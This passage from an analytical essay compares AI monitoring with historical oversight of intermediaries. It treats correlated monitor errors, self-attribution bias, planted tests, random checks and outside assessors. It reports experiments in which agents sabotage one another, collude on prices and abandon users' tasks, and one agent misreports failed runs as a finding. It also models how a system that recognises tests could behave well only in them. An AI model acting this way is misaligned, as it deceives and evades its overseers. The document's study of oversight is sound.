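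Another of Anthropic's experiments offers some support for Drexler. Three instances of the same model had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Identical training did not lead them to cooperate when their instructions conflicted. In a separate game, agents that could talk to one another all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same moment, which left them all worse off.

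The results of the rewriting experiment, which Anthropic ran 120 times with each model, also varied a lot between models. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first taken over by force. Agents that made peace often asked a person to step in, which is what an overseer would want. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a performance contest, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them. If a monitor and an agent could settle their differences this way, giving them opposing goals would offer less protection than Drexler hopes.

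The pricing games challenge Drexler's approach more directly. The sellers colluded even though each had its own profit to maximise, because all of them gained from high prices. Drexler's approach would require the developer to remove such shared gains, for example by ensuring that a monitor gains nothing when an agent succeeds. Peer-preservation would be a serious problem for the approach if it were common between models from different developers, since a monitor could then favour an agent it had no connection with and nothing to gain from.

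Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had raised a more basic objection earlier in 2022. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and that people could not take part in such agreements or reliably check them. Training the systems differently and keeping their channels separate would then offer little protection, because each system could work out what the others would do without exchanging messages. The agents in the pricing games coordinated in a simple way by watching prices, but they had a public board to read and an obvious common interest. None of these experiments tests whether systems could coordinate by analysing one another's code.

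## How AI monitors differ from human intermediaries

A British resident and the emir he supervised grew up in different countries and learned from different people, so one could often see what the other overlooked. An AI monitor may run on the same model as the agent it watches, and even a monitor developed by another company probably learned from much of the same text. This difference weakens oversight more than any other, because a monitor that shares the agent's blind spots will tend to approve the agent's mistakes.

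### When two monitors miss the same case

Suppose that two monitors read the same transcripts and each misses a share *p* of the bad ones. The correlation *r* between their misses is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same cases. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each monitor misses 10% and they err independently, both miss only 1%. If *r* is 0.5, both miss

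0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

The second monitor then removes a little under half of the first one's misses, instead of nine-tenths.

The formula also applies to an agent and its monitor. Suppose that an agent gets 10% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong, and that the monitor compares each one with its own decision, which is also wrong 10% of the time. The monitor's decisions would be 90% correct in a test on random cases. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, so the monitor approves 55% of the agent's mistakes.

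*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that, in groups of three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine the chance that every model is wrong. For example, if three monitors each miss 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%. At 1%, the third monitor usually catches what the other two miss, and at 5.5% it never does.

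### How similar the errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Using a monitor from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes from the models it oversees.

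*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The researchers compared only models from different developers and measured how often two models gave the same answer beyond what their accuracy would predict. They could not say why the trend occurred, though harder questions explained little of it.

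Nine judges may therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

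*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 cases, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 cases, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

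Some of these cases were ambiguous, so a judge could reasonably disagree with the majority of people. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on cases where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. These are their results on 400 pairs:

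| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |

The more accurate groups made fewer errors but shared more of them. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the three leading models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three models were 71% accurate on average, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate.

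A majority vote can also reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

People also share errors, but apparently fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models that forecast 568 events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kohli estimated that ten human judges were equivalent to four to six independent judges, about twice the equivalent for the nine AI judges. That estimate favours the human judges, because their majority defined the right answers.

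The correlation of 0.5 in the earlier examples is plausible for real monitors, but none of these studies asked models to look for misconduct in agents' transcripts, so a company would have to measure the correlation for its own monitors.

### Many agents, one decision

Errors are more dangerous when every instance makes the same one. In Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to create something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

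Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. A company that runs one monitor on all its internal traffic has much less variety. If one district officer in ten would overlook a certain kind of fraud, the fraud survives in a tenth of the districts, and officers elsewhere may notice it and warn the rest. But when a single AI model overlooks the same fraud, it can survive everywhere the company uses that model.

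In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one copy of a model supervised another. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices and gave customers too many discounts. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of each sale. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

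Neither agent objected when an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic attributes the agents' common weaknesses to their shared model, and suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too generous. Only a comparison with a chief executive built on a different model could show how much the shared model contributed to these weaknesses.

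A fixed procedure helped more than the chief executive did. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which led it to quote higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery times. A rule like this works even if the supervisor has the same blind spots as the agent.

### Judging familiar work

A model may also judge an action more kindly when the action appears to be its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions both when they appeared in a new conversation as material from a user and when they appeared as the model's own earlier steps.

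The models were more lenient in the second setting, especially towards bad work. In a new conversation, a model asked to rate its own code scored a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one 99% of the time. When it rated the code in the same response that contained it, this fell to 89%. In another test, models were five times as likely in the second setting to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

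Telling a model that it had written something had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, so developers who test a monitor only on other systems' work may overestimate how well it will check its own.

A separate monitor instance avoids this problem because it reads the action in a new conversation, but it may still favour familiar work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a finding about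 the models it was testing. A monitor that preferred this report to a sound one would pass the error on as a finding.

The preference can extend to similar models. When Goel and colleagues used a large Qwen model as a judge, it marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice test with known answers, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

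More capable monitors may still be biased towards themselves. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased this way and could be more so. But in Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), where models with different trained characters judged the same stories, judges only slightly favoured stories by their own character or model family, although a judge's character did change its scores.

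### What overseers can do with an AI monitor

Some differences help the overseers. For example, AI monitors are easy to copy. A colonial government that needed another district officer had to recruit and train him, and he might still do the job badly. A company with a good monitor can start a thousand copies as soon as it has the computing power. Cost still limits monitoring, as Anthropic's sampling of only 0.2% of some internal traffic suggests, and every copy has the original's blind spots.

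Overseers can also reset a monitor. Noirot and his interpreter worked together for almost 20 years, but a monitor can begin each transcript with no memory of the agent. A reset already clears whatever the model keeps only in its current conversation. It does not erase files that agents leave for one another, such as the shared notebook through which refusals spread at Anthropic. Khullar and colleagues' results show that a fresh start can improve a monitor's judgement, but a monitor without records cannot notice that an agent made the same odd request last week.

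Retraining an AI monitor can correct every copy at once, whereas a colonial governor had to change each officer's habits separately. But the correction may be small. Hossain and colleagues gave three small open models extra training as judges, and their average accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%, while the correlation between their errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15. A developer with more data and a stronger model might achieve much more.

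Retraining also works less well when teacher and student have the same weaknesses. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 kinds of task. The stronger model gained more when its mistakes differed more from its teacher's. Nested oversight that used weaker models as teachers would therefore benefit if the models at successive steps made somewhat different mistakes.

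Overseers can also test a monitor by giving it the same case many times and changing one detail at a time. A human official would remember the case and might guess the purpose of the test. Khullar and colleagues found the bias they report by changing only where an action appeared in the conversation.

Repeating a check reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a monitor has a 30% chance of missing a case each time it reads it, five independent readings will all miss it only 0.24% of the time. If the monitor misses that kind of case every time, more readings won't help. Small changes to the instructions may not help either. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options and made the models' answers more random, but after each change the nine judges were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

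Finally, researchers can partly interpret a model's internal activity, whereas no resident could directly examine an emir's thoughts. This method is still limited, since the probe for false claims described earlier missed many misleading runs. It also requires access that customers of the leading companies generally lack.

Similarity between a monitor and the agent it oversees may even be an advantage. Garg cites research in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, and explained their own internal activity better than more capable models did. If that carries over to monitoring, a copy of an agent could understand it best, but would also be the monitor most likely to share its blind spots.

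### Speed, ability and rewards

AI systems can take many actions before a person reacts. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a computer system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They started programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

An AI monitor can make mistakes much faster than a human official. If it wrongly approves one in 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts it reads each day, it will make 700 such mistakes between weekly review meetings. An official who made one bad decision a day would take almost two years to make as many. A corrected monitor can also replace every copy on the same day, but this does not undo what the agents did in the meantime.

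A growing gap in ability is harder to fix. Colonial officials knew far less about local affairs than the rulers they supervised, but they could usually understand the facts once someone told them. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume this rough equality in ability. A legislature that delegates decisions to a central bank can still assess the results and take the power back. If an AI system understood its overseers much better than they understood it, they could lose the ability to do either.

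Rost also argues that separate safeguards would start to fail together, because demanding reasons, imposing penalties and limiting a system's powers all require someone who can tell what the system is doing. Adding safeguards would then help less than expected, just as adding monitors helps less when their errors overlap. This is an argument about a future superintelligent authority, not a measurement of current systems. Today the gap between AI and human abilities is uneven. Leading models can prove theorems that few people could, but Epoch's staff could still recognise a badly designed experiment.

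The usual rewards and penalties may also not motivate an AI monitor, which has no income, office or reputation to lose. Overseers can replace a bad monitor to prevent further mistakes, but the prospect of replacement won't necessarily make it more careful. If it does care about continuing to run, it also has a reason to hide its mistakes.

Training rewards work differently from a salary. Developers use them to adjust the model so that it is more likely to behave in ways that scored well. The model may keep behaving that way after training without expecting any payment. This is useful if the training rewarded accurate reports, but dangerous if it rewarded agreeable ones.

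### Do the economic models still apply?

An agency rent is economists' term for what an agent gains from being hard to observe, beyond the least he would accept for the job. The illegal surcharges of Qing magistrates are an example. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed iterated amplification, described a scenario in which people gradually lose control to AI systems that pursue easily measured targets or seek influence. The economist Robin Hanson used the idea of agency rents to question this scenario. He took it to mean that rents would grow so large that delegation left people much worse off. He argued that this would be very unlike the cases economists had studied, and that anyone who expected such a difference should have to justify it.

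Christiano answered that the scenario did not need unusually large rents. AI systems could gain ordinary amounts of wealth and influence while doing their jobs, then use them later to take a larger share of control. The models Hanson had in mind calculate how much an agent can take, but not what the agent will do with it afterwards.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic research, consulted several economists, and concluded that the research neither contradicted Christiano's scenario nor had much bearing on it. Despite a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. They therefore leave out accidents like one the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic and it succeeds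 by using up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Carlier and Davidson thought that other gaps mattered less. AI systems do not earn wages, but a model could replace wages with something else they value, such as computing power. Most of the models also assume that courts enforce contracts, an assumption that would fail if an AI system were too powerful to punish. One reader objected that people mainly direct AI systems by shaping their motives, not by signing contracts with them. This removes the need for a court only if the developer has given the system the intended motives.

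Hanson replied that one could criticise any theory for its assumptions, and that human principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. He thought economists could model this unawareness too. Carlier said the economists they had asked expected to learn little from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions about the unknown action. Hanson answered that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

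Tirole's formula for the reward a monitor needs to stay honest still holds when the agent is more capable, but the overseers may put the wrong number into it. The required reward rises with what the agent gains from concealment. Suppose 60% of a bribe's value reaches the monitor. Overseers who think the agent can gain at most 50 will set the reward at 30. If the agent has found a use for the concealed information that they never imagined, worth 100, the reward should have been 60.

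In the earlier example from Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, a penalty of five units was enough because effort cut the chance of a visible disturbance by 20 percentage points. If an agent could hide nearly all signs of neglect, that difference might shrink to one point and the penalty would have to be 100 units, and if it could hide every sign, no penalty would work.

Carlier and Davidson also pointed out that competition could reduce rents, since copying an AI system is much easier than training another worker. But copies that all act alike may not compete, just as the sellers in the pricing games didn't. Incentive models therefore remain useful when people understand a monitor's options and rewards affect its motives. Williamson's formula and the formula for shared misses need neither condition, because they depend only on error rates. Overseers can measure those rates only on cases where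 somebody can recognise an error.

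## Auditing the monitors and planting test cases

Overseers can appoint an auditor to check a monitor, but then someone has to check the auditor, and any further auditor would need checking too. Overseers can also plant test cases with known answers among the real ones, which lets them judge the monitor without relying on anyone else's report.

### Taking money from the till

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, worked out when such tests give a monitor enough reason to do the job. The 2010 draft begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who has no time to count the till, so she pays Bob to count it every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays extra for a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and if she pays extra for a clean report, he will report that all is well. If his pay doesn't depend on the report, he has no reason to lie or to count.

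Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

Suppose that Bob values the effort of counting at $10, that Ann takes money on 10% of nights, and that the till matches on all the others. If she pays the same for every correct report, Bob can skip the counting, always report that the till is fine, and be right 90% of the time. Counting raises his chance of being paid by only 10 percentage points, so the payment would have to be at least $100 a night. Ann can spend much less if she pays more for the rarer answer, for example $11.11 for a correct clean report and $100 for a correct mismatch:

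| What Bob does | Average pay | Left after effort |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports truthfully | 90% × $11.11 + 10% × $100 = $20 | $10 |
| Always reports that the till is fine | 90% × $11.11 = $10 | $10 |
| Always reports a mismatch | 10% × $100 = $10 | $10 |

Counting is now as good for Bob as either shortcut, and slightly higher payments would make it better. Rarer tests require larger rewards. If Ann took money on only 1% of nights, she would have to pay Bob $1,000 for catching it.

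In a version of Rahman's model with a worker and a monitor, the owner usually tells the worker to work but occasionally tells him, in secret, to shirk. The monitor is paid only if his report matches what the owner told the worker to do. The owner doesn't need a second monitor to check the first, because he already knows the right answer. Rahman also shows that a monitor's shortcut doesn't matter if it would lead to the same reports as proper checking whatever the worker did, since it would catch the same violations.

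The scheme breaks down if the worker tells the monitor about the instruction, since both can then avoid effort. AI overseers can reduce this risk by writing the bad transcript themselves, so no agent can tip off the monitor. They can then use the monitor's score to decide whether to keep, retrain or replace it. Security agencies have long used similar tests on people. US airport inspectors sometimes see images of bombs that their employer added to the X-ray screen, and New York police investigators once dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see who handed them in.

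### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies often choose and pay the auditors who check them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

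*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees an audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges also repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

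Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their boiler smoke. When the colleges took their own readings, 59% were over the limit. The auditors' figures also clustered just below it, as the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit shows:

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
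| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

The colleges' readings ruled out an innocent explanation for the auditors' figures, namely that plants were aiming to stay just within the limit to save money on filters.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the existing system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants then reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

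Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each. They expected repeat readings to do little on their own, because an auditor who depends on the plant for his next contract still gains from a reputation for leniency. The repeat readings worked much like Ann's secret withdrawals. Pollution varies from day to day, so an auditor who had not measured it could not reliably guess what the colleges would find.

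### Road projects in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied the effect of more frequent audits by the same auditors. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction, officials in some villages learned that a government audit was certain, up from the usual chance of about 4%. Afterwards, engineers dug samples from each road, checked local prices and wages, and compared what the road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

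Guaranteeing an audit reduced the missing share of spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such experiments. Audits became about 25 times as likely, yet missing spending fell by less than a third. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which could not prove theft, and prosecutions were rare. J-PAL adds that many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt.

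Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to relatives, so some corruption may have shifted to forms the auditors weren't looking for. Overseers who test a monitor on only a few kinds of misconduct could encourage a similar shift if the agents learn which kinds the monitor catches.

Olken also tried to get more villagers to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money. On average, this had little effect on missing spending. But Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit, and that this effect disappeared where there was an audit. They argue that a credible audit can discourage people from keeping watch themselves. Employees at AI companies might likewise become less watchful if they assume that the monitor will catch whatever they notice.

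### When an AI cannot tell a test from real work

Ann's scheme depends on Bob not knowing which nights are tests. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models the same problem for an AI system whose goals may conflict with its overseers'. If a system with conflicting goals can recognise tests, it will behave well in them and misbehave once the overseers put it to work, so they learn nothing from the tests.

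Now suppose that the system cannot tell tests from real work and does not remember earlier cases. Overseers could arrange this by giving each case to a fresh copy. The system then has to behave in the same way, on average, in both settings. It gets nothing if the overseers reject it, loses 1 if they deploy it and it behaves well, and gains *R* if they deploy it and it misbehaves. If the overseers deploy it only after *N* perfect results, a system that behaves well with probability *p* in each case can expect to gain

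*p*^*N* × [(1 − *p*)*R* − *p*].

Good behaviour helps it to pass but is worth nothing to it afterwards. Its best choice is

*p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1),

which is always below 1, so it takes some risk of being caught in every test. The chance that it passes them all falls quickly as the overseers add tests:

| Tests | Chance of passing all, *R* = 1 | Chance of passing all, *R* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
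| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 13% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 0.2% |

Chen and colleagues call this screening. Overseers who can tolerate some misbehaviour can instead discipline the system by deploying it as long as it behaves well in a large enough share of tests. With *R* = 9 and very many tests, they could set the required share just under 90%, and the system would behave well slightly more often than that in both tests and real work. This may be acceptable for drafting emails, but not for guarding passwords. Disciplining also requires the overseers to commit to the rule in advance, which screening does not.

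Screening can still work when the system recognises some of the tests, as long as every clue it might see in real work also appears in tests. Suppose that *R* is 9 and that the system recognises 90% of tests but can't distinguish the rest from real work. With 50 tests, its chance of passing is about 22%, roughly the same as with five tests it couldn't recognise. The overseers therefore need about ten times as many tests. Screening fails if some clue appears only in real work, because the system can wait for that clue before it misbehaves.

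The same reasoning applies to a monitor inclined to let certain misconduct through, since any case it ignores might be a planted test. A monitor that is merely careless doesn't weigh this risk, and ordinary tests can expose its carelessness.

### Models that recognise tests

Models already recognise many tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved since then, so the rate is probably higher now.

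The problem has also affected safety assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. But its main objection was that the model might have recognised the tests of its alignment, which would make good results less reassuring. METR added that its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

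Recognition can make a poor monitor look good. Suppose that a monitor catches 95% of bad transcripts when it recognises a test but only 50% otherwise, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured score is

80% × 95% + 20% × 50% = 86%,

although it catches only half of the real cases.

Overseers may be able to hide tests from a monitor more easily than from an agent. An agent can explore its surroundings and notice that a website is fake, but a monitor usually just reads a transcript. The overseers could take a real transcript, change a few steps to add misconduct, and ask another model to pick out the altered steps. If that model did no better than chance, the monitor would probably struggle to recognise them.

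A system that would never knowingly cause harm may behave worse when it suspects that a real situation is a test, as Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident. Uncertainty about what is real is therefore a risk, even though it may lead a system with bad intentions to behave better during tests.

### What random checks can prove

Overseers can also choose a random sample of real transcripts for people to read. The monitor cannot recognise these checks, because overseers choose the sample only after it has judged the transcripts.

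Suppose that people check 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week for a year and find no case of misconduct that the monitor missed. If a share *f* of all transcripts contained such a failure, the chance that 2,600 checks would find none is (1 − *f*)^2,600. This falls to 5% when

*f* ≈ 3 / 2,600 ≈ 0.12%.

The overseers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.12%. In 10 million transcripts, that still allows some 11,500 failures. To bring the limit down to 100 failures, they would need about 300,000 checks without finding one. At 20 minutes each, that is 100,000 hours of reading, or a year's work for about 50 people.

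The calculation also assumes that the readers recognise every failure they see. If they overlook half, the limit doubles. A year of checks that finds no failures is also almost no evidence against rare failures, although it is good evidence against common ones. If 100 of the 10 million transcripts were bad and the monitor missed them all, 2,600 random checks would still find none of them about 97% of the time.

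Checking only flagged transcripts finds more misconduct, but it shows only how many of the monitor's alarms are correct. A monitor could be right every time it raised an alarm and still miss nine-tenths of the bad transcripts. The 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read each week are selected automatically, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate like the one above.

Planted tests are much better than random checks for measuring how a monitor handles rare misconduct, because every planted case is a bad one. If a monitor catches 450 of 500 planted cases, its catch rate for cases of that kind is about 90%, give or take 3 percentage points, and nobody has to read the transcripts to measure it. But the result applies only to the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought to plant. Random checks can find unexpected kinds if they are common enough, so overseers have reason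 to use both.

### How companies test their monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of harmful things a misaligned agent might do, and count how many the monitors flag. GovAI concluded in a 2026 study that outsiders could not assess either company's monitoring from what that company had published. It knew of no other AI company that had published anything about its monitoring.

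GovAI wanted companies to report the share of output they monitor for each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. In the earlier example of two filters, the monitor caught 90% of attacks but only 36% reached a person. If that company also monitored only 25% of its agents' output, and its reviewers escalated 80% of the cases they received, the share of attacks that anyone acted on would be

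25% × 36% × 80% ≈ 7%.

If the company published only the 90%, readers could not work out the 7%. GovAI also recommended that synthetic attacks resemble those a real misaligned agent might attempt, since otherwise even a complete set of figures could mislead.

A company that writes its own test attacks may overlook the same things in them that it overlooked when building the monitor. An outsider can help find these gaps. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

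### Outside assessors

Outside assessors have gained much more access to AI companies in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

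The METR team's six members can use Anthropic's internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may disclose any such removal and whether its findings depended on the removed information.

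Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older, stricter agreement that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers saw only the company's internal version of the risk report.

The new terms led to much heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help its competitors. The two cases suggest that assessors with deeper access learn more, including more that they cannot publish. METR did publish a table of the important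 evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. A monitor's summary usually includes no such record of what was left out.

Assessors with this access can still disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

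The assessors also have limited time. METR's October assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 working hours, enough to read about 3,300 transcripts at 20 minutes each if the team did nothing else. Outside assessors therefore have to rely on samples, summaries and AI tools, much as the company's own overseers do.

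A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many people with such ties.

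The Gujarat experiment suggests which of these objections matter most. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, apart from free use of its models, so it had less reason to please the company than the plants' auditors had to please their clients. But Anthropic still chooses its assessors and, if Gyges is right, can end their access at any time. Matching the Gujarat reform would require someone other than Anthropic to assign the assessors and a separate team to repeat some of their checks.

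## Rival intermediaries, rotation and direct channels

Auditors and planted tests check how well an intermediary does his job. Rulers also tried to change the job to give him less power to abuse, by exposing him to rivals, moving him before he could settle in, or arranging to hear directly from the people beneath him. Overseers can do the same with AI monitors, but each change removes some of what made the intermediary useful.

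### Ruling families in Sierra Leone

Britain declared a protectorate over the interior of Sierra Leone in 1896 and governed it through paramount chiefs, who collected taxes, judged disputes and controlled land. Local notables elect each chief for life, but only from the chiefdom's recognised ruling families. Chiefdoms have between one and twelve such families. In *Chiefs*, Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson (2014) used this variation to study what happens when a chief has rivals. A family that faces several others needs wider support to win the next election, and is more likely to lose it after governing badly.

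No official list of the ruling families existed, so researchers interviewed oral historians and family elders in all 149 chiefdoms. The number of families often depended on accidents. The founder of Bagbo died in 1884 without a son, other families supplied the next chiefs, and the chiefdom now has four ruling families. Simbaru always had a male heir and still has only one ruling family. Chiefdoms with more families had not faced higher tax assessments around 1900, which suggests they did not start out richer.

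The 2013 draft of the paper compares the quarter of chiefdoms with the fewest families, 1.8 on average, with the quarter that had the most, 7.7. The larger number went with literacy about 7 percentage points higher, where the average was 37%, and with 13 points less moderate or severe anaemia among young children. The first few rivals seem to matter most. The estimate for literacy is

change in literacy = 0.046 × ln(new number of families / old number),

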